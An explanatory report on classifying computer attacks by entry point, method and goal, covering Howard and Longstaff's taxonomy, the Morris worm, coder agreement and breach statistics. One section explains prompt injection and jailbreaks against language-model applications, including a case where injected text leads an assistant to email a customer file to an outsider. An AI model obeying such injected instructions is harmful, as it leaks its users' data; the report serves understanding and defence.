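# Entry points, methods and goals in computer attacks: how one goal is reached by many paths, from classical security to language models

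## What entry points, methods and goals are

A computer attack is a deliberate attempt to make a computer system do something, or give something up, without its owner's permission. Security analysts describe an attack by its entry point (where the attacker gets in), its method (what the attacker does after that) and its goal (what the attacker wants). Distinguishing the three is useful because attackers can reach the same goal through different entry points and use the same entry point for different goals.

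The vocabulary for describing attacks took some time to settle, and parts of it are still unsettled. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, complained that organizations could not combine or compare their records of attacks because each used its own terms. They refined a small set of general terms using reports of Internet incidents that the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University had collected since the late 1980s. They define an attack as "a series of steps taken by an attacker to achieve an unauthorized result", where unauthorized means not approved by the system's owner or administrator. The definition depends on permission and intent, not technique. A tester whom a company pays to break into its own server is therefore not carrying out an attack, even though a criminal would take the same steps. An employee who deletes a database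 by mistake does real damage, but that is not an attack either.

For example, suppose a company keeps its customer records on an internal server, and an outsider wants a copy of one confidential customer file.

### Terms for the parts of an attack

The *entry point*, also called the *attack vector*, is the route by which the attacker first reaches the system, such as an email to an employee, a server that accepts connections from the Internet, or an infected USB stick. Together, a system's entry points make up its *attack surface*, which CISA's *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines as all the ways in which an adversary can enter a system and potentially do damage.

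A *vulnerability* is a weakness that allows an unauthorized action. Howard and Longstaff sort vulnerabilities in hardware and software by where the mistake lies. A design vulnerability is a flaw in the plan itself, so it remains even if the programming is flawless. An implementation vulnerability is an error in carrying out a sound plan. A configuration vulnerability comes from the settings, for instance when an administrator leaves the default password on a system account. The *vulnerability* page in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists eighteen definitions, several of them nearly identical. Most also include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. Under this wider definition, a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who telephones also has a vulnerability. NIST warns on the glossary's front page against treating its entries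 as "official" or "preferred" definitions, so the wider definition is optional, but it is more useful because many attacks exploit people rather than software faults.

An entry point is different from a vulnerability. Every company receives email, but an attacker can use it to get in only if there is also a weakness, such as an outdated document viewer or an employee who types a password into a fake login page. Vulnerabilities also occur deep inside a system, where the attacker finds them long after entry.

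The *payload* is the part of an attack that does the harm, as distinct from whatever delivers it. When an employee opens an infected email attachment, the payload is the program that starts running. The attacker can replace that program with another without changing the text of the email. Some attacks, such as logging in with a stolen password, have no payload in this sense because the intruder brings no program.

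*Method*, or *mode of operation*, covers what the attacker does between first contact and the goal, such as gaining further rights, moving to another machine or copying data. Howard and Longstaff distinguish, for example, between authenticating and bypassing. An intruder who logs in with a stolen name and password authenticates, since the credentials are valid even though they belong to somebody else, while one who exploits a flaw to reach the account without logging in bypasses the login. Both reach the same account, but a second login check, such as a code on the account owner's phone, hinders only the intruder who logs in.

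A successful attack ends in an *unauthorized result*, a technical effect that the owner did not approve. Howard and Longstaff list five such results: increased access, disclosure of information, corruption of information, denial of service, and theft of resources (using someone's computers or networks without permission). The *goal*, or *objective*, is what the attacker ultimately wants. They list four kinds: challenge or status, political gain, financial gain, and damage. An attack can be successful by their definition without achieving its objective, as when an intruder copies a customer file to sell it but finds no buyer.

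The line between result and goal depends on how many times one asks "what for?". In the running case, we stop at the file. The goal is for this attacker to have a copy of it, and we leave the reasons unspecified. This goal is still more specific than the result, which is disclosure. If the file leaks only to a third person, it has been disclosed, but the attacker has not reached the goal.

One possible attack on the customer file looks like this in the terms above.

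| Term | Common synonym | In this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Attack vector | An email to an employee |
| Vulnerability | Weakness, flaw | An outdated document viewer |
| Payload | Malicious code | A program in the attachment that gives the attacker remote control |
| Method | Mode of operation | The attacker uses the employee's rights to search the server and copy the file |
| Unauthorized result | Technical effect | Disclosure of information |
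| Goal | Objective | A copy of the customer file |

### One goal by many routes, one route to many goals

The email in the table is an example of *phishing*, which means sending deceptive messages that lead the recipient to reveal a password or open something harmful. The same attacker could instead exploit a known flaw in a company server that lacks the latest security update, or bribe an employee who already has access to the records. The attacker gets the same file each way, but nearly everything else differs. The email depends on someone's misjudgment, the server attack on a neglected update, and the bribe on a procedure that lets one clerk export records without a second person noticing. A mail filter may stop the email, but it doesn't protect the server or prevent the bribe. The bribe probably leaves the least suspicious technical record, because every login is genuine and the owner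 has not approved only the delivery of the file to an outsider.

The same entry point can serve different goals. If a phishing email captures an employee's password, what happens next depends on who sent it. An extortionist encrypts the company's files and demands money for the key. A spy reads the correspondence for months and takes care to change nothing. A fraudster waits for a large invoice and replaces the bank details on it. In the first hour, the company's security staff could hardly tell which of these attacks they were facing.

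Official guidance can use the word "objective" for a step toward a goal rather than the goal itself. TechTarget's *CISA, NSA, FBI publish phishing guidance* reports that the US agencies named two primary objectives of phishing, which are obtaining login credentials and installing malware (harmful software). This report treats both as steps, since few attackers want a password for its own sake and either step could lead to extortion, spying or fraud.

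Reporting rules for US federal agencies separate the effect of an attack from its entry point. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), from the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, give an agency one hour to report a possible compromise after its security staff identify it. The agency must state the impact on its services and information. It adds the attack vector if it knows it, and may at first answer "unknown". US-CERT moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process so that agencies would send the first notice sooner. The form has no field for the attacker's goal, presumably because the victim can seldom tell what it was.

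### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Analysts usually sort the harm from an attack into three types, one for each property of information that an owner wants to protect. *Confidentiality* means that only authorized people can see the information. *Integrity* means that it stays accurate and complete. *Availability* means that authorized people can access it when they need it. With the customer file, an attacker can breach confidentiality by copying it, integrity by altering the payment details in it, and availability by encrypting it so that the company can no longer open it.

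These families also appear in American law. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which US-CERT quotes, defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or one that violates the law or security policies. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (2023) applies the same three properties to a person's exchange with a language model. An outsider may read the exchange, change it in transit, or prevent the user from having it.

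People say that an intruder "stole" data when the intruder copied it. Howard and Longstaff define copying as reproducing something and leaving the original unchanged, and stealing as taking it and leaving nothing behind. An attacker who copies the customer file harms only confidentiality, and the company may not notice, since the file is still where it was. Taking the only laptop that holds the file harms availability as well. They also distinguish copying from reading, which matters for an encrypted file because an intruder can have a copy without knowing what is in it.

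The three families do not cover every attack. Howard and Longstaff point to intruders who only want more access, and to intruders who use a machine without slowing down anyone else's work. Someone who runs private computations on a company's idle servers at night is using other people's property, but need not disclose, corrupt or block any information. They also object that an analyst learns very little about attacks from so few categories. The categories also describe effects, so they do not identify the attacker's goal. Encrypting the customer file causes a loss of availability whether the attacker wants a ransom or wants to ruin the company.

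### Two senses of "attack vector"

"Attack vector" causes the most confusion of these terms. In its narrow sense, it means only the entry point. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) uses this sense in classifying attacks on language models along several dimensions, and it separates the vector from, for instance, the phase of the model's life in which the attack takes place. IBM's *What is an attack vector?* uses a similar but broader sense, defining a vector as a "pathway or method" for gaining unauthorized access. Its examples are social engineering (talking people into giving access), insiders and compromised suppliers.

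In the wide sense, the term covers the whole route to the target. Tenable's *Attack Vectors*, the documentation for a security product, defines the vector as the route by which the attacker gains access to a critical asset. This must be the wide sense, because the product calculates the possible routes and uses their length as one factor in finding the riskiest, and an entry point has no length.

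The list of attack vectors that US-CERT prescribes mixes entry points and methods with other kinds of category. Email, web and removable media are entry points. "Attrition", which covers both guessing passwords by brute force and flooding a service until it fails, is a method. "Improper usage" is a breach of the rules by an authorized user, who may mean no harm, and "loss or theft of equipment" includes a misplaced laptop. US-CERT wants a common set of terms for notifications, and the list may be good enough for that. It is a poor basis for ranking entry points, because its categories are of different kinds. Such a ranking would compare email with attrition, for example, although both can occur in the same attack.

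From here on, *entry point* has the narrow sense. An *attack path* is one complete sequence of steps from an entry point to a goal. Analysts often draw the paths to a single goal as a branching diagram called an attack tree.

### The parts of a language-model application

Applications built around a language model have entry points, methods and goals like any other software, but they also have some parts that other software lacks. Developers train a *language model* on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and the model produces whole answers by repeating this prediction. A chatbot or office assistant consists of such a model and ordinary software around it. The model's context is the text it processes at one time, and the *context window* is the limit on how much text fits. The *system prompt*, in which the developer sets out what the application is for and how it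 should respond, usually comes near the beginning of the context. The user's question follows it.

The software around a model can also add material to the context. In *retrieval*, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them before the model answers. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, gives the example of a financial assistant. When a user asks about a company's cash flow, the application supplies documents on the company's results along with the question. A *tool call* is model output that the software treats as a command, for example to search a database or send an email. An *agent* is a system that works in a loop. The software carries out the model's command, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again until the task is done.

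All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. NIST traces many of these applications' weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, which lets an attacker place instructions where the developer expected only data. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a flaw known for decades, in which an attacker enters database commands in a form field meant for something like a name.

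*Prompt injection* means placing attacker-written instructions in the text that a language model processes. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application, which requires only the ability to send the model a query. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in outside content that the application later reads. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists documents, web pages, emails, code repositories, tool results and retrieved items as possible carriers. The attacker needs control over some of that content but never has to open the application, because an employee can unknowingly trigger the attack by asking for a summary of the morning's email.

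A *jailbreak* is input that makes a model do what its training or instructions tell it to refuse. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* separates jailbreaking from prompt injection, while NIST treats a jailbreak as a kind of direct attack through the prompt. NIST also lists jailbreaks under enabling misuse, a goal it adds to availability, integrity and privacy. The two terms are easiest to keep apart if "injection" refers to how the attacker's instructions get into the text and "jailbreak" to the refusal they overcome, so one input can be both. The attacker who wants the customer file may not need a jailbreak. If the company's assistant is allowed to look up customer records and send email, mailing one file to an outside address combines two actions it performs every day.

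## Classifying an attack in separate columns

The attacker can get the same customer file through the phishing email, the neglected server or the bribe. To compare or count such attacks, an analyst has to record each one in the same format. In 1998, Howard and Longstaff reviewed the existing lists of attack types, in which each attack gets one entry, and found that the lists did not work for real attacks. They proposed a table of seven columns instead, in which the analyst makes a separate choice in each column.

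### Why a single list fails

A 1995 handbook on computer crime lists 24 terms for attacks, including viruses, logic bombs, password sniffing (collecting passwords as they travel over a network), masquerading and excess privileges. A virus is code that copies itself into other programs, and a logic bomb is code that does harm when a condition is met, such as a certain date. A virus may contain a logic bomb, so an analyst could classify it under either term. Better definitions would solve only part of the problem, because attackers combine methods. An intruder who sniffs an employee's password and then logs in as that employee has used both password sniffing and masquerading.

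A longer list of attacks takes more work to apply and still doesn't show how the entries relate to each other. The researcher Frederick Cohen published a list of 39 terms in 1995 and one of 96 in 1997, and he thought a complete list was impossible. In the handbook's list, a virus is something the attacker uses, excess privileges are a weakness the attacker finds, and denial of service is something the victim suffers. One attack can involve all three. Categories can overlap in short lists too. Cheswick and Bellovin, in a book on firewalls, sorted attacks into seven categories, including stealing passwords and social engineering, and an attacker who phones a clerk and talks them into revealing a password is doing both.

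Howard and Longstaff judged these lists by six criteria, which they took from a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso:

- mutually exclusive: no attack fits two categories
- exhaustive: every attack fits some category
- unambiguous: the definitions leave no doubt about where an attack belongs
- repeatable: the classification comes out the same regardless of who does it
- accepted: the categories are logical and intuitive enough for people to adopt them
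- useful: classifying attacks gives some insight into the field

Howard and Longstaff concede that a list built carefully from real cases could be exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous and repeatable, but they still reject such lists because the categories are not intuitive and nothing connects them. This objection is weaker than the one about viruses and logic bombs. A company that only wants to know how many attacks of each kind it suffered last year might be content with such a list. They also expect any classification, including their own, to fail to meet some of these criteria, since information about attacks is often imprecise.

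### The seven columns

Their own scheme follows the attacker's steps from left to right. For this they drew on earlier work, including a scheme that treated attacks as a series of actions and a table of perpetrators against effects.

| Column | What the analyst records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who attacks | Hackers, spies, terrorists, corporate raiders, professional criminals, vandals, voyeurs |
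| Tool | The means of exploiting a vulnerability | Physical attack, information exchange, user command, script or program, autonomous agent, toolkit, distributed tool, data tap |
| Vulnerability | The kind of weakness | Design, implementation, configuration |
| Action | The step the attacker takes | Probe, scan, flood, authenticate, bypass, spoof, read, copy, steal, modify, delete |
| Target | What the action is aimed at | Account, process, data, component, computer, network, internetwork |
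| Unauthorized result | The technical effect | Increased access, disclosure of information, corruption of information, denial of service, theft of resources |
| Objective | The attacker's purpose | Challenge, status or thrill; political gain; financial gain; damage |

Howard and Longstaff sort attackers by what they want. A corporate raider, for example, is an employee who attacks a competitor's computers for financial gain, and a voyeur wants the thrill of seeing sensitive information. The attacker's category in the first column therefore largely determines the objective in the last. An analyst who writes "vandal" has already said that the objective is damage, so the table's seven columns offer fewer than seven independent choices.

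Howard and Longstaff call the tool column the hardest to define. Information exchange means getting information from other attackers or from the victims, so it includes social engineering. An autonomous agent is a program, such as a virus, that operates without its user. A toolkit is a package of ready-made attack programs. An attacker places a distributed tool on many machines, which later attack one target at the same time. A data tap picks up the electromagnetic radiation that a computer gives off.

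Most attacks involve several of these categories of tool. A toolkit contains scripts, and somebody has to type a command to start it. Howard and Longstaff's rule is to record only the highest category, on a scale that rises from user command through script or program, autonomous agent and toolkit to distributed tool. If an intruder types three commands to start a toolkit, the analyst writes "toolkit". The rule makes the categories exclusive in practice, but the record omits the lower tools. The scale also leaves out physical attack, information exchange and data tap. An email that persuades an employee to open a harmful program involves both information exchange and a program, and the rule does not rank one above the other.

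The actions include probing, which examines one target, and scanning, which goes through many targets to find those with a certain property. Flooding means overloading a target by accessing it repeatedly. Spoofing means giving a false identity in communication between machines, for instance a forged sender address. Targets are either logical (an account, a running program or data) or physical (such as a computer or a network).

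Howard and Longstaff's definitions are not always consistent. They say in one passage that authentication is generally associated with an account or a process and not with data, but in another they include opening a file among its uses. So two careful readers could classify a password-protected file differently.

### Events, attacks and incidents

The columns combine into three units, each contained in the next. An action and a target together form an *event*. The action must be intended to cause a change but doesn't have to succeed, so an employee who logs in produces an event, and so does one who mistypes a password. Nearly all events are authorized and of no interest to security staff. An *attack* consists of an event, the tool and vulnerability that made it possible, and the unauthorized result. An *incident* consists of an attacker, one or more attacks, and an objective. Howard and Longstaff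 group attacks into one incident when the attackers, methods, objectives, sites and timing set them apart from other attacks.

The theft of the customer file by email is one incident with two attacks.

| Column | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Script or program | User command |
| Vulnerability | Implementation: a flaw in the document viewer | Configuration: the employee's account can open every customer record |
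| Action | Bypass | Copy |
| Target | Computer | Data |
| Unauthorized result | Increased access | Disclosure of information |

The attacker and objective columns apply to the whole incident. The analyst must leave both empty here because the company does not know who took the file or why.

Howard and Longstaff have no column for the entry point. An analyst can partly reconstruct it from the first attack in an incident, but the table above doesn't mention email, and a program that arrived on an infected USB stick would produce the same entries. Anyone who wants to compare entry points has to add a column for them. The method, as this report uses the term, corresponds to several columns and often to several attacks, while the goal corresponds roughly to the objective.

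The nesting is still useful for defenders. Howard and Longstaff point out that an attacker must connect all seven columns, so a defender can try to break the connection at any of them. The company could repair the document viewer, restrict what the employee's account can open, or encrypt the file so that a copy is unreadable.

### Counting the combinations

The columns also allow a rough count of how many different attacks could lead to the same result. Suppose the result is disclosure of information. The analyst can combine 8 tools, 3 types of vulnerability, 11 actions and 7 targets:

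8 × 3 × 11 × 7 = 1,848

This is an upper bound, because the multiplication treats every combination as possible. Howard and Longstaff say that some pairs of action and target are unlikely or impossible, and they give the usual targets for five of the actions. For instance, reading and copying generally apply to data, and stealing applies to data, a component or a computer. Applying only those five restrictions (and taking their word "system" to mean a computer) reduces the 77 pairs to 52 and the total to 1,248. Many of the remaining combinations also make no sense. A data tap only listens, so it cannot delete anything, and deleting a file does not disclose it. If the last step is copying data, as with the customer file, only the tool and the vulnerability can vary, which leaves 8 × 3 = 24 combinations.

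The figure of 1,848 counts single attacks, so it is far too low for whole attack paths, which can consist of several. Two attacks in a row, each with a given result, allow 1,848 × 1,848 combinations, or about 3.4 million. These counts don't measure how likely a combination is, and an analyst needs breach statistics for that.

### The Morris worm in the columns

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The attack is a good test of the scheme because several people analyzed the program within days and published their findings.

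Those who analyzed the program did not agree on what to call it. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), which describes the work of a team at MIT, calls it a virus. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) calls it a worm because it ran by itself and did not attach itself to other programs. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a report by the US General Accounting Office, follows popular use and calls it a virus. Both viruses and worms are classified as autonomous agents in the tool column. The program also ran scripts and guessed passwords, but the column records only the highest tool, so these do not count.

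The program had several ways into a computer. Howard and Longstaff's categories came ten years later, so the coding below is retrospective.

| Route | Vulnerability | Action | Target | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program | Configuration: a debugging option left switched on | Bypass | Computer | Increased access |
| "Finger", a program that gives out information about users | Implementation: no check on the length of the input | Bypass | Computer | Increased access |
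| Trusted hosts, which let users of one machine into another without a password | Design: trust in a machine instead of a person | Authenticate | Account | Increased access |
| Guessed passwords | Configuration: passwords that are easy to guess | Authenticate | Account | Increased access |

The routes differ in the middle columns but have the same entry in the last one. They were also alternatives, since Spafford reports that the program marked a machine as infected as soon as one of its direct methods worked and did not try the others.

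Some of the coding is debatable. The debugging option let a sender give a command where the mail program expected an address. Testers used it, and many suppliers and administrators left it available. Howard and Longstaff count leaving a vulnerable service switched on as a configuration vulnerability, but one could also blame the design, since the option worked as its programmer intended. Sources also count the routes differently. Spafford lists three routes of infection and treats password guessing as a separate stage that led the program to further machines. Hoy and colleagues list four methods of attack, as does *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the criminal case against Morris.

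The variety of routes misled the defenders. When administrators learned that the program arrived by mail, many shut down their mail service, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake. The program kept coming in by the other routes, while messages about how to stop it failed to reach those sites or arrived up to twenty hours late. At MIT, a machine with the debugging option turned off was infected anyway, which led the team there to suspect the finger program. Renaming the compiler and the linker, which turn source code into something a computer can run, worked much better because the program, whichever route it used, first sent over a small piece of source code that the victim's machine had to compile.

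The damage was that computers slowed down, and some stopped working, because the program infected the same machines repeatedly. In the Second Circuit's account, Morris wanted to avoid this. The program was supposed to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy. He feared that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had it copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes", and he underestimated how often the check would happen. Spafford found a slightly different mechanism in the code, in which one copy in seven never took part in the check. He and Eichin and Rochlis also found that a copy set to quit kept working for some time first.

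Howard and Longstaff define denial of service as *intentional* degradation or blocking. Morris did not intend this, so by their wording theft of resources fits better, since the program certainly used other people's computers without permission. But an analyst would naturally record it as denial of service, and the word "intentional" seems to be a mistake in the scheme. It brings the attacker's purpose into a column for technical effects, and an administrator with a frozen machine cannot tell whether anyone meant to freeze it.

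According to the court, Morris's objective was to demonstrate how inadequate the security of computer networks was. None of the four objectives quite matches that. The closest is "challenge, status or thrill", which would make him a hacker in the first column. He had not set out to damage anything, but he was still convicted, because the law at the time required the prosecution to prove that he intended the unauthorized access, not that he intended the harm. The judges therefore treated access, harm and purpose as separate matters, much as the columns do.

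Only a criminal case established the program's purpose on the record. In 1988, Spafford could only infer from the code that it was "benign in intent", since it changed no files except its own on the machines it entered and sent no information out. His inference depended on there being only one version of the program, because an attacker could have released a harmless version widely and a harmful one on a few chosen targets. He thought this very unlikely. In *Modeling Computer Attacks*, Undercoffer and Pinkston object more generally that intrusion-detection software cannot tell whether the attacker is a terrorist or a teenager, or whether the motive is money or curiosity. They would drop the columns for the attacker and the objective and keep only what is observable at the target. They are surely right about automatic detection. But in a record that investigators complete months later, an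 empty column for the objective does little harm, provided that nobody fills it with guesses.

The worm also shows how much a count depends on its unit. By Howard and Longstaff's definitions, it was one incident made up of perhaps thousands of attacks. Nobody knows the exact number. According to Hoy and colleagues, the press figure of about 6,000 infected computers seems to come from an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected, which somebody then applied to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked around put the figure between 1,000 and 3,000.

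### Testing whether a classification is repeatable

Howard and Longstaff do not report a test in which two people coded the same incidents independently. Such a test is not difficult to run. For example, two analysts could each read the same 100 incident reports and label every incident either "phishing" or "stolen password".

| | Second analyst: phishing | Second analyst: stolen password | Total |
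|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: phishing | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First analyst: stolen password | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 incidents, so their agreement is 0.70. This looks respectable, but two people who applied the labels at random would also agree fairly often. Each analyst uses "phishing" for 60 percent of the incidents and "stolen password" for 40 percent. By chance alone they would both write "phishing" in 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the cases and both write "stolen password" in 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, which makes 0.52 together. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between coders, subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the coders could have gained over chance:

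kappa = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These analysts achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is poor by Howard and Longstaff's criterion.

Both analysts report 60 cases of phishing and 40 of stolen passwords, but they disagree on 30 of the 100 incidents. A manager who saw only these totals would think they agreed on every incident.

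The likely cause is that one analyst codes the first step and the other codes the step that gave the attacker access. In 15 of the disputed incidents, a phishing email captures a password, and the attacker then logs in with it. The first analyst writes "phishing" and the second "stolen password". In the other 15, the order is reversed. The attacker buys a stolen password for one employee's mailbox and uses it to send a phishing email to a colleague, who opens the attachment and lets the attacker into the server. The first analyst writes "stolen password" and the second "phishing". Both analysts follow a sensible rule consistently. If all 30 incidents had followed the first order, the disagreements would all be in one cell of the table, and someone would probably have noticed that one analyst reported far more phishing than the other.

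The two analysts need a form with one field for the first step and another for the step that gave access. More training in what "phishing" means would not resolve their disagreement, because both already know what it means. With Howard and Longstaff's scheme, they would record two attacks in each of the disputed incidents and could then agree on all of them. Even with separate columns, two analysts could still disagree about whether to classify the debugging option in the mail program as "configuration" or "design", and only a test like this one would show how often that happens.

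### What other classifications separate

Other researchers chose different categories, usually because they wanted the classification for a different purpose. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, classified flaws in programs and documented 50 real ones for designers, programmers and administrators. According to *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, they recorded how each flaw got into the system, at what stage of the system's production, and where in the system it is located. They can therefore distinguish a back door that a programmer planted deliberately from a mistake. Howard and Longstaff can't easily do this, because they define implementation and configuration vulnerabilities as the results of errors.

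Landwehr and colleagues count viruses and Trojan horses (harmful programs disguised as useful ones) as flaws. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats Howard's objection that the flaw in an infected system is the defect behind the infection, not the virus. In Howard and Longstaff's terms, Landwehr's scheme merges tool and vulnerability. An administrator who removes the virus but leaves the defect can expect another virus. Howard and Longstaff also complain that a real attack would fall into several of the scheme's categories, but this seems unfair because the scheme was meant to classify flaws.

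Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997) classified an attack's technique separately from its result. As Undercoffer and Pinkston summarize them, the techniques are bypassing intended controls, active misuse of resources and passive misuse of resources, and the results are exposure, denial of service and erroneous output. These two columns can record that a bribed clerk and an outside intruder caused the same exposure in different ways. But the technique column combines three of Howard and Longstaff's columns (tool, vulnerability and action), so it does not show whether the intruder exploited a programming error or a bad setting.

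Undercoffer and Pinkston's own scheme classifies attacks by the component under attack, the means, the consequence and the attacker's location. Howard and Longstaff have no category for location. Undercoffer and Pinkston applied their scheme to two collections of known vulnerabilities. The most likely consequence was denial of service in the first collection and full control of the machine in the second. They attributed the difference to selection, because the second collection consisted of public warnings that CERT issued only for widespread and serious problems. They used the same categories both times, so a good classification does not correct for a skewed sample.

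Any fixed set of columns leaves something out, as the missing entry point shows. Hansman and Hunt addressed this weakness with a taxonomy that has four dimensions and lets users add more. It appeared in print in 2005, though *Towards a Cyber Conflict Taxonomy* (Applegate and Stavrou, 2013) dates it to 2004. An analyst could add a dimension for a new kind of information without reworking the old ones, but two organizations may add different dimensions and lose the common language that Howard and Longstaff wanted.

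AVOIDIT, a 2009 taxonomy from the University of Memphis, includes the attack vector and splits what Howard and Longstaff call the unauthorized result into an operational impact and an informational impact. According to Applegate and Stavrou, its structure also lets analysts classify attacks that combine several methods, which earlier taxonomies did not. For the customer file, an analyst could record the takeover of the employee's account as the operational impact and the disclosure of the file as the informational impact. If the attacker took over the account but left without the file, only the informational impact would need to change.

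## How often different entry points lead to the same outcome

The company with the stolen customer file would need thousands of other cases, all recorded in the same format, to find out whether attackers usually get in by email or through a neglected server. Two yearly reports come close to providing this. The telecommunications company Verizon combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law enforcement agencies and insurance brokers. Mandiant, which Google owns, reports on intrusions it investigated for clients. Both reports record the attacker's entry point separately from what happened afterwards.

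### How VERIS records an incident

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses a coding scheme called VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which has four main parts. The *actor* is whoever caused the incident, and can be external, internal or a business partner. The *action* is what the actor did, in seven categories: hacking, malware, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. The *asset* is what the action affected, such as a server, a laptop or a person. The *attribute* is the property the asset lost: confidentiality, integrity or availability.

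The theft of the customer file by email would look roughly like this in VERIS:

| Part | Entries |
|---|---|
| Actor | External, motive unknown |
| Action | Social (the phishing email), hacking (the flaw in the document viewer), malware (the program for remote control) |
| Asset | Person (the employee), user device (the employee's computer), server |
| Attribute | Integrity, confidentiality |

Integrity has an entry even though nobody altered the file, because Verizon counts it as a loss of integrity when an attacker manipulates an employee into clicking a link or installs software without permission.

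Howard and Longstaff's rule keeps only the highest tool, but here coders can enter several values in each part, so the percentages in Verizon's report can add up to more than 100. Hacking occurred in 64 percent of breaches, malware in 63 percent and social actions in 21 percent.

VERIS also covers accidents, which Howard and Longstaff's definition of an attack excludes. For example, VERIS classifies an employee who leaves confidential papers on a plane as an internal actor who made an error. Verizon calls any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability an *incident*, and reserves *breach* for incidents with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party. Only 88 of 525 incidents involving lost or stolen equipment count as breaches, perhaps because the owners often could not tell whether anyone had read the data.

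None of the four parts is the entry point. Verizon works it out from the first action that it can determine in each breach.

### Entry points across all breaches

Verizon's latest figures cover incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. The entry-point analysis uses about 20,000 breaches and leaves out errors and misuse by insiders. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers calendar year 2025. Mandiant describes its sample as more than 500,000 hours of investigation, which does not show how many cases each percentage is based on.

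| Entry point | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing without live contact | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deception in live contact | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access gained by an earlier intruder | not listed | 10% |
| Compromised website or malicious advertisement | not listed | 8% |
| Insider | excluded | 6% |
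| Third party | 48%, overlaps with other rows | 5% |

In *pretexting*, the attacker invents a story to persuade the victim to do something, often by phone. A typical target is a help desk that resets passwords. Verizon and Mandiant both separate pretexting from ordinary phishing because the defenses differ; a mail filter, for example, can't stop a phone call.

The two reports agree almost exactly on how common exploited vulnerabilities are, but on little else. They also disagree about the trend in exploits, which rose from 20 to 31 percent within a year in Verizon's data, while Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) had already put them at 33 percent of the 2024 cases. Part of Verizon's increase may reflect changes in its data rather than in attackers' habits, since its contributors change from year to year and it has started to collect more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns. The decline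 in stolen credentials is better supported because it appears in both reports, from 22 to 13 percent at Verizon and from 16 to 9 percent at Mandiant.

### Ransomware as one outcome

Ransomware is malicious software that makes data unusable, usually by encrypting it, so that the attacker can demand payment. In VERIS, ransomware is an action and the loss of availability is its effect. It is a useful outcome for comparing entry points because the goal is nearly always money and several organizations publish data on how attackers got in.

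In Verizon's data, ransomware's share of breaches rose only slightly, from 44 to 48 percent, in the same year that exploits overtook stolen credentials as the most common entry point. Those entry points cover all breaches, so they are only indirect evidence of how ransomware gets in. Mandiant gives entry points for ransomware alone. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organizations had been hit by ransomware in the previous twelve months. Quinn (2025) reports figures from the insurer Coalition for its ransomware claims in 2024.

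| Entry point for ransomware | Mandiant | Sophos survey | Coalition claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access gained by an earlier intruder | 30% | – | – |
| Exploited vulnerability | 27% | 18% | 29% |
| Brute force (guessing passwords) | 20% | 6% | – |
| Stolen credentials | 10% | 23% | 47% |
| Compromised website | 10% | – | – |
| Malicious email and phishing | – | 50% | – |

In all three sources, attackers reach the same outcome by several common routes, and no route accounts for more than half of the attacks. Each route's share also changes over time, while the outcome stays the same. Access from an earlier intruder rose from 15 to 30 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases between 2024 and 2025. Exploits fell by 14 points in Sophos's survey, which implies a share of about 32 percent the year before.

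Mandiant's largest category, *prior compromise*, covers attacks in which another group had already gained access, but it doesn't show how that group got in. One group breaks into many organizations and sells or hands over the access to another, which deploys the ransomware. In 2025 the first group most often got in through compromised websites, so the table's 10 percent for websites understates how many of these attacks began there. The two groups also have different goals at different times, since the first can earn money whether or not the victim pays a ransom. The handover sometimes takes less than 30 seconds, which leaves the company very little time to react to what looks like a minor infection.

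Sophos and Mandiant disagree most strikingly about email. Half of Sophos's respondents blamed malicious email or phishing, but email is not among Mandiant's named categories, and all the unnamed ones together make up only 3 percent of its ransomware cases. Some of the earlier intruders in Mandiant's data presumably used email too, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. A manager's survey answer is also weaker evidence of the entry point than a forensic investigation.

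### Why the figures differ

Chance explains very little of the differences between reports. Verizon puts the margin of error for its full set of breaches at no more than 0.9 percentage points. The larger differences come from whose cases a report includes and how it classifies them.

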